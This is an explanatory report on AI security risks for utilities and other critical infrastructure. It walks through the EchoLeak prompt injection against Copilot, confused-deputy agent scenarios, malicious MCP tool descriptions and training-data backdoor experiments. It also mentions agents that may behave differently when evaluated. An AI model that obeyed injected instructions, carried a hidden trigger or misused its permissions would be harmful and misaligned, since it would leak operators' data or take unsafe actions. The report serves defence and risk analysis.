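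Microsoft had three defences in place. One filter looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved websites limited where Copilot could fetch content. The researchers found a gap in each. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said his team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

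Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the work on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

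Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use, but it was researchers who extracted the data. The case shows that the method worked against a widely used and defended product, but not that criminals or spies have used it. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, though outsiders can't easily check this because Microsoft runs the service and holds many of the relevant records.

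Such a leak could harm a utility even if its assistant had no connection to the plant. CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and control-logic diagrams among the documents that remain valuable to attackers for a long time. Engineers email these documents to each other and keep them in shared folders, and an office assistant searches both.

Similar flaws came before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in the same product, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and gathered data from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link before the data left. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, affected users who had connected the agent to their Gmail accounts. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computers and network could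 miss the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and the provider fixed it in early August, with no public evidence of victims.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an outsider obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft classed it as command injection. INCIBE, Spain's cyber security institute, also uses that category in its vulnerability database entry for EchoLeak, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Command injection is broader than prompt injection, so the shared label does not show that the two flaws had the same cause.

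Gruss blames the underlying design, in which agents process trusted and untrusted data together. "Imagine a person that does everything he reads," he told Goldman. His company sells protection against such flaws. The comparison is also exaggerated, since models ignore many injected instructions. But the sequence of flaws fits his diagnosis, because vendors have closed particular routes for extracting data while models still receive instructions and documents as one text.

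### From reading to acting

The same maintenance assistant could have any of three levels of authority, and the harm that injected text can do grows with each.

| Level of authority | Example | What injected text could cause | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Answers technicians' questions | False advice or a leak of documents | The technician's own checks, and limits on where the system can send data |
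| Drafts | Prepares a work order for approval | A harmful order in the correct format | An approver who checks the order against an independent source |
| Executes | Files the order, books a crew or changes a setting | A harmful action before anyone has read about it | Limits on the agent's permissions, and safety interlocks |

Calling an assistant "read-only" can be misleading. Copilot could not send an email by itself, but EchoLeak still got data out because the program that displayed Copilot's answers could make requests over the internet. An operator therefore has to check every way information can leave the system, including through features that people don't usually think of as tools.

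Having an assistant draft an action for a person to approve, instead of executing it directly, adds protection only if the approver checks something besides the draft, such as the pump's actual readings or the original notice from the supplier. Otherwise, the approver sees only a form with the right equipment number and a plausible reason, which may be one of dozens that day.

An agent that executes its own decisions removes this pause. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Agents also work in several steps, each using the result of the one before. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional system of cooperating agents in which one agent invents an answer under heavy load and the others accept it as true. An agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions into the system and compromises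 another agent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate permissions on behalf of the wrong person. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments.

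The attacker doesn't need a password for the financial system. That system checks that the agent is authorised to approve payments, but not who caused it to make the request. The logs then show an authorised agent taking authorised actions, so investigators may take longer to notice the fraud.

An insider can exploit the same weakness openly. The agencies imagine an employee outside the privileged IT group asking a software-update agent to install a security patch and, in the same message, to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

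One remedy is to limit the agent to the rights of the person it works for. This would stop the employee, who could not have cleared the logs without the agent. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot gathered only material its user was allowed to see. The user asked a legitimate question, and the attacker's instructions came in a document.

The agent's permissions therefore have to be limited to what the task requires, as well as to what the user is allowed to access. An assistant that summarises repair tickets doesn't need access to the payroll files, even if the manager using it can open them. The agencies also recommend checking permissions at each request instead of once at start-up, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done.

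Reddy and Gujral propose restricting what the system does with text based on where the text came from. For example, the software would never combine emails from outside the organisation with internal documents in the same input. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. However, a maintenance assistant that ignores all outside text will also miss a supplier's genuine safety warning.

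### Connecting agents to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for messages between AI systems and other software that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. If a technician asks an agent when a pump is due for inspection, the model turns the question into a structured request. A client program passes the request to an MCP server, which matches it to a suitable tool, such as the maintenance calendar. The tool's reply returns to the model as text, so it can also carry injected instructions.

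The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) finds that the protocol's adoption has outpaced its security, largely because it leaves most protections to whoever builds the system. Checking who is making a request is optional, and many systems don't do it. Those that do often fail to distinguish permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. Many systems also keep poor logs or none, which would make it hard to trace a bad work order back to the text that caused it.

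Approval is another weak point, because if a user approves a connection only once, the server can later change what it does without asking again. The NSA cites a demonstration by security researchers in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp add-on and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool was harmless when the user installed it, but the server later changed the tool's description, which the model uses to decide how to use the tool. The new description induced the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The agent was a confused deputy, because it used its access to the trusted add-on on behalf of the malicious server.

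The NSA's central recommendation is to treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review. It also advises organisations to:

- separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data
- run each tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the tool needs
- filter the connections that the system makes to the outside world
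- record every use of a tool, including whose identity was behind it
- search their own networks for MCP servers that nobody approved.

The NSA's document on MCP mentions users in industries such as finance, law and software development, but doesn't discuss industrial plants. A utility is more likely to encounter the protocol first on its business network, where CISA places most language models and agents. For the boundary between the business and OT networks, CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An attacker who manipulates an agent on the business side of such a boundary can't use it to send a command to a pump, but the agent could still write a harmful work order that a technician carries out by hand.

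### How well do the defences hold?

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following injected text. They include filters, labels on outside content, extra training, and a second model that checks each planned action against a policy. Other defences, such as narrow permissions, sandboxes and human approval, limit the damage if the model follows the text anyway.

Defences that try to recognise or resist an attack have an uneven record. Those in Copilot failed against researchers who studied them and adapted their attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. The NSA describes security proxies, which inspect the messages between agents and tools, as limited and still maturing.

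Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. That figure depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A defence that does well against a fixed list of known attacks may still do badly against someone who sees which attempts fail and rewrites them.

Even an impressive figure can mislead. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of injection attempts, and that an attacker sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

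1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same blocked email again will probably fail again, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts. A filter that misses 1% of advertising emails is a good filter, but the same rate offers little protection when a single success can expose a substation's network diagrams.

The agencies also warn that the results of agent security tests can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect real conditions. In their view, this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. *AgentRedBench* (2026) is more realistic because it uses dynamic attacks on agents connected to business software, but a utility's tickets, tools and permissions will differ from those in any published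 test, so a published success rate is a poor forecast of what would happen at that utility.

Limits on an agent's permissions work whatever the attacker writes. If an agent has no means of changing a pump's settings, no wording can make it do so. But these limits can weaken over time, as staff grant an extra permission for an urgent job and nobody removes it. They also can't prevent misuse of the permissions the agent needs. For example, an attacker could get an agent that reschedules inspections to postpone one that should have gone ahead.

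### How much autonomy should an agent have?

The arguments for more autonomy are speed and cost. CISA accepts that agents can automate routine tasks, improve maintenance schedules and support decisions. OT vendors build AI into their equipment, including models that predict a grid's frequency, and CISA expects devices with AI that helps engineer and modify control. Requiring a person to approve every step removes much of the time saved. A supervisor who approves hundreds of harmless requests a week may also stop reading them, and the approvals then take time without protecting anyone.

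In July, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI to improve their cyber security. In the same advice, it warned that combining autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges creates opportunities for prompt injection.

Official advice is firmest on safety decisions. CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make these decisions because the models may fabricate answers, and an attacker may be able to choose the false answer through prompt injection. Speed is also a weaker argument for using AI inside a plant. CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some industrial processes, and conventional controllers and safety interlocks already handle many of the reactions that can't wait for a person.

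ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks everywhere. They also suggest that an organisation first consider whether it could simplify a repetitive task or stop doing it.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Most of the benefits CISA lists come from scheduling, routine work and advice to staff, and an operator can get these without letting a language model make safety decisions. The restrictions also don't come only from governments. The oil company BP, several technology and security firms, and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to CISA's guidance, though they may not endorse every recommendation.

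The actions that are harder to classify by risk are those that look minor but sometimes aren't. If an agent postpones a pump inspection, anyone can reschedule it the same afternoon, but that won't help if the bearing has already failed. Operators therefore have to consider how long a mistake could go unnoticed, as well as how easy it is to undo.

Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, in which the operator limits an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm it could do. The system has narrow permissions, people approve its important actions, and staff can undo its changes. The agencies add that autonomy should grow in stages, with evaluations to show when to extend or withdraw it. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

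Increasing autonomy in stages depends on the kind of evaluation that the agencies themselves consider immature. If a maintenance agent handles a year of genuine tickets correctly but never receives a malicious one, its record is no evidence of how it would respond to prompt injection. An operator can get some evidence by planting harmless test instructions in its own tickets and supplier notices before each increase in the agent's permissions. The operator would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, since the new version may respond differently to the same text.

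## How can one supplier's compromise reach many operators?

A vendor usually updates the model behind a maintenance assistant for all its customers at once, so an attacker who gets into the vendor's systems may be able to change it for all of them too. Twenty water utilities may have separate networks, staff and passwords and still depend on that one model. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. An outage at a shared provider can also cause this kind of failure, without any attacker.

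### From training data to the plant

Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything that developers and operators need to build, deploy and run an AI system, from data and model weights to cloud services and update channels. Suppose a pump manufacturer sells utilities an assistant that diagnoses faults. The assistant uses a language model that another company trained on a huge amount of general text. The manufacturer fine-tuned this base model, which means it trained the model further on a smaller set of maintenance examples.

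| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Web pages, purchased datasets or sensor records | The developer who collects and filters the data |
| Base model | The model's weights, or the copy that others download | The developer, the download site, or a buyer who compares the file with the developer's original |
| Fine-tuning | The maintenance examples | The company that does the fine-tuning |
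| Software libraries | Code that connects the model to other programs | The library's maintainers, security firms and users who see odd behaviour |
| Hosting | The running model, its settings and customers' data | The cloud provider or the manufacturer |
| Equipment vendor | The product's standing instructions, permissions and bundled software | The vendor's testers, or the operator during acceptance tests |
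| Integrator, who installs the system | Connections, passwords and access rights at the plant | The operator, by inspecting its own network |
| Update channel | Almost any of the above, after the acceptance tests | The vendor, or an operator who tests each update |

An attacker near the start of the supply chain can reach more operators but has less control over the result. Someone who plants text on public web pages doesn't know which developers will collect it, which vendors will use the resulting model, or what the model will be allowed to do in a particular plant. An attacker who compromises an integrator may reach only a few plants, but can learn which pumps they use and who has access to them. An attacker who compromises a software library or update channel can reach many operators and get results quickly.

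Products from different vendors may contain the same base model or library, so buying from several vendors reduces this risk less than it seems to. CISA therefore advises operators to make vendors explain the supply chain of the models in their products, including where the models are hosted.

### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. Suppose the pump assistant has a backdoor that makes it describe a failing bearing as healthy whenever a repair ticket contains a certain part number. The assistant would do well in the utility's acceptance test unless one of the test tickets contained that number.

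More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. If the assistant handles 10,000 randomly chosen tickets without a dangerous mistake, the utility can be 95% confident that such mistakes occur on fewer than about 0.03% of similar tickets, because

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But the calculation applies only to tickets like those in the test. An attacker who can write a ticket chooses when the trigger appears, so the trigger's rarity in normal work only makes the backdoor harder to find.

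### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

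The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the standard set-up, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a short piece of text such as part of a word. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

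They then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the share that the 250 documents made up was

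420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same text would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of that length.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. This result may matter more to the pump manufacturer, because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, one of whom could be an attacker.

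The experiment has several limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach such a model a complex method of stealing data. Finally, the researchers put the documents directly into the training text, which an outsider can't do.

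### Reaching the training data, and surviving what follows

An outsider can post text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They multiplied the chance that a collected web page has comments (3.4%), the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text (71.9%), and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters (5.5%):

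0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If about 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated commenting. But they simulated the comments instead of posting them, and they used one public filtering system, so the success rate may be quite different for a commercial developer. The method of posting also matters, since text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data at all.

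Some developers also use a model to reword web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewording removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but about two-thirds of the false claims they planted survived. A plausible but wrong statement about a pump might therefore be harder to remove than a document that looks damaged.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands to a computer. In the most successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, and poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test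 prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

But 0.1% of the training text amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a less effective trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, a figure from a single training run. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned text than making it produce gibberish, although an attacker with many chances may need to succeed only once.

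The evidence on model size is mixed. The success rate in Hu and colleagues' experiment rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a milder poison that made a model favour one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the two experiments planted different behaviours, so neither trend is a safe guide to the models that utilities buy.

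Inspecting each dataset separately may also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and asked it to write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request mentioned the name Michael, and none of the lists contained German. A second model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name to the fine-tuning data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

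The researchers attribute this to the poisoned lists always combining the task with the name, so nothing in those lists showed which of the two went with German. The clean lists had the same task without the name, which made the name the more likely explanation. Similarly, if every failed pump is the same make and at the same site, a maintenance manager can't tell whether the make or the site is the cause, but records of that make working well elsewhere point to the site.

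The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. In principle, a utility could complete a supplier's hidden backdoor by adding its own clean records. The experiments used artificial behaviours, but they are a good reason to test the model after it has been trained on the final mixture of data, rather than rely on checking each dataset separately.

### Two compromises of the same AI package

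These backdoors were all built in laboratories, but criminals have attacked more directly, through the ordinary software around AI models. LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application switch between language models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the code stole passwords and access keys. A researcher at FutureSearch reported the problem after the code severely disrupted his computer.

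The attack seems to have passed through another supplier first. LiteLLM's developers believed it began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases, according to their statement in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU. TeamPCP had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had replaced its passwords and keys after a previous break-in but had not cancelled all the old ones at the same time. It said the attackers could have used an old one that still worked to steal the replacements.

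Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this is not the number of users. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, wrote of stolen credentials from "likely thousands" of affected environments and expected further break-ins and extortion. The developers said that customers running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were safe because the image used specific, unchanging versions of its components.

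NHS England (2026) told health organisations on 25 March to check for the two versions and report any compromise immediately. It did not name an affected organisation, and neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine named a power, water, health or transport operator among the victims. The lack of named operators is weak evidence that none were affected, because criminals can use a stolen password months later and the victim may never find out how they got it.

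Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. They used stolen access tokens for GitHub, where developers store and manage code, to both submit and approve malicious packages (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). An approval step gives little protection if the attacker holds the token that grants approval. This time they reached Docker as well as PyPI. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the attack stole credentials and loaded further code from elsewhere.

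Model repositories are exposed too. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a site from which developers download AI models, confirmed an intrusion by an AI agent. An intrusion doesn't by itself show that anyone altered a model, but a vendor that had downloaded one would need to check whether it had been altered.

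### What leaves the operator

An AI vendor may also hold a utility's engineering diagrams and a stream of its process data, such as pressures, flows and voltages. A single pressure reading soon loses its value, but CISA warns that a model trained on such readings may retain information from them for much longer. Months of flow data could show which pumps a town depends on and when its reservoir is usually lowest. A thief who broke into a vendor with forty customers might get this information about all of them.

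CISA advises operators to have the contract state where the vendor stores their data, how the data travels, how the vendor encrypts it, and whether the vendor may use it for training. Operators should also consider which foreign governments could give the vendor orders. They should ask whether the product can run on their own premises and whether staff can switch off its AI features. CISA also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. A small utility may have little power to negotiate, but the vendor's answers would still improve its threat model.

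Contracts don't cover tools that the organisation never bought. Shadow AI is the unapproved or undocumented use of AI at work, without a security review or logging. Thapa and colleagues' examples include asking a public chatbot for help with troubleshooting, writing code or analysing an incident. An engineer who pastes a substation's network diagram into a chatbot discloses sensitive information, and using the chatbot's answer can also introduce errors. If the chatbot writes a short program to convert sensor readings and gets the units wrong, the program may go into daily use without anyone else knowing where it came from.

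Because nobody records shadow AI, managers can't easily tell how much of it there is. A ban may reduce it but may also lead staff to hide it. An approved assistant that does the same job removes much of the temptation and gives the operator a log to examine when something goes wrong.

### What bills of materials, signatures and provenance records can detect

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product and their versions. A utility with an SBOM for every product could have searched the lists for the two malicious LiteLLM versions in minutes, without calling each vendor. CISA recommends that operators request SBOMs from OT vendors. However, an SBOM helps only after somebody discovers that a component is dangerous. On the morning of the attack, LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have looked like any other entry. An SBOM may also leave out tools that developers use only while preparing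 a release, which is how LiteLLM's developers used Trivy.

Thapa and colleagues recommend an AI bill of materials, which can also list the base model and the datasets. CISA considers the minimum contents the same for AI as for other software, and refers readers to a G7 working group's ideas for additional entries. Even a complete dataset entry records only where the data came from, so it would not reveal that a model trained on the data has a backdoor.

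A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since. Checking the signature would reveal that someone had replaced a model on a download site, but not that the model already contained a backdoor when the developer signed it. Someone who steals the key can also sign a malicious version.

A provenance record connects a release to the source code and the process that produced it. Checking for one could have caught the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. Researchers at Endor Labs found that those versions contained code missing from the project's public source code, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. The attackers in October had the project's own access tokens, so their packages may have had more convincing provenance.

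The checking system can also have flaws. npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages, offers Trusted Publishing, which lets developers release packages through a registered build process instead of with a stored password. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a flaw in this system exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack. This exposure is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

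Provenance is harder to check for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can compare a package with its source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Confirming that the weights came from the stated data would require repeating the training, which would cost far more than a utility could spend and might not reproduce the weights exactly.

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean training data, and that checking what an agent is about to do is more practical. The limits that contain prompt injection, such as narrow permissions and human approval, therefore help against backdoors too. Operators can also install each update at one site first, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release. But the delay leaves known flaws unpatched for longer at the other sites, and a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear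 during the trial would still reach them.

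## What changes when operators depend on AI?

Once an operator's staff and procedures have adapted to an AI system, the operator depends on it, and the same fault does more harm. For example, a water utility's forecasting model may sometimes produce a bad pumping schedule. In the first month, a planner who still makes her own estimates in a spreadsheet notices the error within an hour. Five years later she has retired, nobody has updated the spreadsheet, and one person covers a night shift that used to have two. The model may make fewer mistakes by then, but each one lasts until somebody notices the reservoir running low. A threat model can therefore go out of date even if the software hasn't changed.

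### How much AI operators use

The highest recent figures for plants and grids come from Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026). Cisco, which sells network equipment, surveyed more than 175 decision-makers at utilities with annual revenues above $100 million, so small utilities were left out. In their industrial operations, 17% reported mature AI deployment, 45% broad deployment across several sites, and 23% early deployment in selected areas, while 15% were still exploring or piloting AI. Cisco combines the first two groups to conclude that 62% of utilities use AI "at scale". The answers don't show whether the AI was forecasting demand or controlling equipment. Across all industries in the same research, 61% had AI in live operations and 20% called it mature, according to RCR Wireless (2026).

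Other surveys found much less AI adoption. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on a survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption in asset management as "almost nonexistent". Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) covers only AI for protecting OT from cyberattacks. Two security vendors sponsored that survey, in which 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for several security functions and 5.0% had agents in production. The surveys asked different people about different uses of AI, so these results don't contradict Cisco's.

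S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies. It reports that these companies had invested in agents faster than other industries and put more emphasis on uses that need little or no human intervention, even though they expected only 43% of the past year's projects to pay for themselves within 12 months.

The hospital figures mix clinical and office work. The US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was predicting risks to inpatients, but billing and scheduling were growing quickly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. Fewer hospitals used generative AI, at 31.5% in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital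 Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

All these surveys measure AI use, which is a poor indicator of dependence because a hospital may use a model every day and still manage well without it. The most relevant figure comes from the Nozomi survey, in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service. The other respondents may not know how much they depend on AI until it fails.

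### Five dimensions of risk, and a constructed case

Thapa and colleagues designed their five risk dimensions to describe how AI changes the consequences of a failure as well as its causes. They sorted 226 sources by dimension, and a source could fall under more than one.

| Dimension | Question | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | 157 |
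| Infiltration pathways | How can attackers get in through data, models and suppliers? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread between infrastructure systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what decides the outcome when something goes wrong? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect the failure, contain it and recover? | 35 |

The counts measure how much people have written about each dimension, not how often failures occur. Only about a tenth of the sources deal with how failures spread, and Thapa and colleagues say this is because the spread is hard to observe.

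Their example of a grid operator's assistant brings the dimensions together:

1. A company that runs high-voltage lines installs a vendor's assistant. The assistant searches manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures.
2. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update. This is an infiltration pathway, and AI may have helped the attacker to prepare it (capability emergence).
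3. During a disturbance on the grid, the assistant recommends a diagnostic or switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure.
4. The human operator, who is short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the recommendation. The operator has formal control authority but no practical way to check the advice in time.
5. The action breaks nothing by itself. It may change the settings of protective equipment or the assumptions behind the generation schedule, which puts neighbouring systems under strain. Other tools reuse the same false information, so the error spreads (cross-system propagation).
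6. Staff take a long time to find the cause. Nobody has settled whether the vendor or the operator is responsible, and there is no procedure for an AI failure (response capacity).

Thapa and colleagues constructed this hypothetical sequence to illustrate their framework. The evidence for its steps varies. EchoLeak showed that an outsider's email could manipulate an office assistant, and experiments support the fourth step, but the spread to neighbouring systems remains largely conjecture. The full sequence can also be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each of the last five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the first step would lead to the full sequence about 3% of the time.

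The same failure could also happen without an attacker. If someone forgot to update a note on the grid's layout after a line was rebuilt, the assistant could give the same bad advice and the last four steps could follow.

### Automation bias, skill erosion and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, or act on its wrong advice.

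Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured how often students missed problems in a simulated flight task. All the students watched a set of accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

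*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how professionals respond to wrong advice by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced radiologists still dropped from 82% to 46%.

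Neither experiment took place in a control room, and a system whose suggestions were wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust in daily work. The basic finding is still well supported. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that people exercised weaker oversight when an automated aid gave them an answer. The review predates today's language models. Thapa and colleagues expect the models' persuasive writing to make the problem worse, which is plausible but needs testing on people who run plants.

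Skill erosion takes longer to appear. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but it cites no experiment. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Bowel examinations are also a daily task, whereas control-room staff might restart a plant by hand once in several years, so that skill can fade with or without AI.

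Alarm fatigue makes people trust a system too little. A plant with the Singapore testbed detector's rate of two false alarms in seven hours would have about 200 a month. If one real attack a month also set off an alarm, staff might reasonably stop hurrying to investigate each alarm.

Correcting one of these problems can worsen another. If an engineer raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss more real faults. Staff who have learned to wait for an alarm are less likely to notice those faults themselves.

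### When many operators share a provider

The clearest recent case of common-mode failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for software that watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion. No attacker or faulty AI model was involved. The update made the software try to read a 21st item of data when the program supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests had not exposed the mismatch because earlier updates had never used the 21st item.

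CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them one by one. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

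AI services can create the same kind of dependence. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 80% of US hospitals that used predictive AI used models from their records vendor. A single vendor's mistake could therefore affect hospitals that share no staff or buildings. Buying from different vendors may not prevent this because, according to ARI, only a handful of companies build the base models, and they train them on overlapping data. ARI cites NIST's term "algorithmic monoculture", which describes many organisations making decisions with the same model and therefore tending to fail together.

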